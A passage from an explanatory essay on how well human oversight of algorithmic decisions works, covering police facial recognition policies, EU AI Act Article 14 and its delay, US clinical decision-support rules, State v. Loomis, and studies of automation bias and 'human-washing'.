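Telling people that AI output is only a lead has not always worked. The Jacksonville Beach police had a written policy that facial recognition results were "strictly investigative leads", but it did not specify what other evidence an officer needed before seeking a warrant. Detroit and Indiana now bar police from basing an arrest only on a match followed by a photo line-up. This rule addresses the double-counting because officers need evidence that did not come from the match, however convinced they are.

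Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, including some that courts use, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on it. Awareness helps only partly, since teaching Skitka's students about automation errors reduced only their errors of commission, in which they followed incorrect automated advice.

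Article 14 also requires at least two trained people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on certain kinds of biometric identification, although the law allows exceptions for police. The face-matching experiments suggest that reviewers who know what the software found will lean towards its answer. If both reviewers know the result, their confirmations are therefore weaker evidence than those of two people who have not seen it.

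These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. EDRi, a digital rights group that opposed the change, lists human oversight among the delayed safeguards in *AI Omnibus deal*. So in December 2026, Article 14 is law but does not yet bind anyone. Before the final deal, Soares (2026) warned in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the act is not retroactive, so a longer delay gives companies more time to release systems that it will never cover.

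**US law exempts some clinical decision-support software** from regulation as a medical device. One condition, set by Congress in 2016, is that the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images, such as X-rays, doesn't qualify and is still regulated as a device.

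The test concerns only what a doctor could review, not what she does review or whether the review would help. In Chanda and colleagues' trial, physicians could read the passages behind each answer, but they often gave up a correct answer when a passage seemed to support a wrong one.

The Food and Drug Administration, which applies the test, warned in its 2022 guidance that a single recommendation was more likely to cause automation bias than a list of options. In January 2026 it relaxed its position for cases where only one option is clinically appropriate. The evidence that lists are safer is weak, since radiologists in a study by Spitzer and colleagues followed wrong diagnoses more often when they saw a list of five.

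In ***State v. Loomis***, Eric Loomis objected that a judge had considered his score from COMPAS, a risk assessment instrument, even though he could not see how the company that made it had calculated the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges may consider such scores if the report containing them includes written warnings, for example that the method is a trade secret, that scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about bias against minorities. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, which left the ruling in place.

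Every score comes with the same warnings, so unlike the Lahore team's warning light, they don't help a judge tell a good score from a bad one. They are more like the word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment, which made no difference. The Wisconsin warnings may even lead some judges to rely on the scores too little, because most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied would have done better to follow the algorithm more closely.

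The requirement for independent reasons is a weak check on what influenced a judge's decision. Once a score has convinced her that a defendant is dangerous, the other evidence may look stronger too, as it did to the students in the Quest case. She could then give reasons that she sincerely believes are independent of the score. Having her write down her reasons before she sees the score would be a better check.

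### When any human reviewer will do

Having a reviewer can make a decision seem fairer even if the reviewer does very little. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had seen an algorithm's recommendation.

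People usually consider decisions by machines less fair than those by human judges. Giving a human the final say, even one who barely examined the recommendation, removed this gap among white and conservative participants but only narrowed it among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate.

Participants may value having a person who is accountable for the decision, whether or not that person catches errors, so their responses weren't necessarily careless. The experiments measured perceived fairness, not accuracy. But if people are equally satisfied with a careful review and a token one, courts will face little public pressure to pay for careful review.

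Some services already give the human a secondary role. Suttle describes an AI arbitration service that the American Arbitration Association launched in 2026. A person reviews and validates the AI's output, and the association's chief technology officer said the idea was "to let the AI lead".
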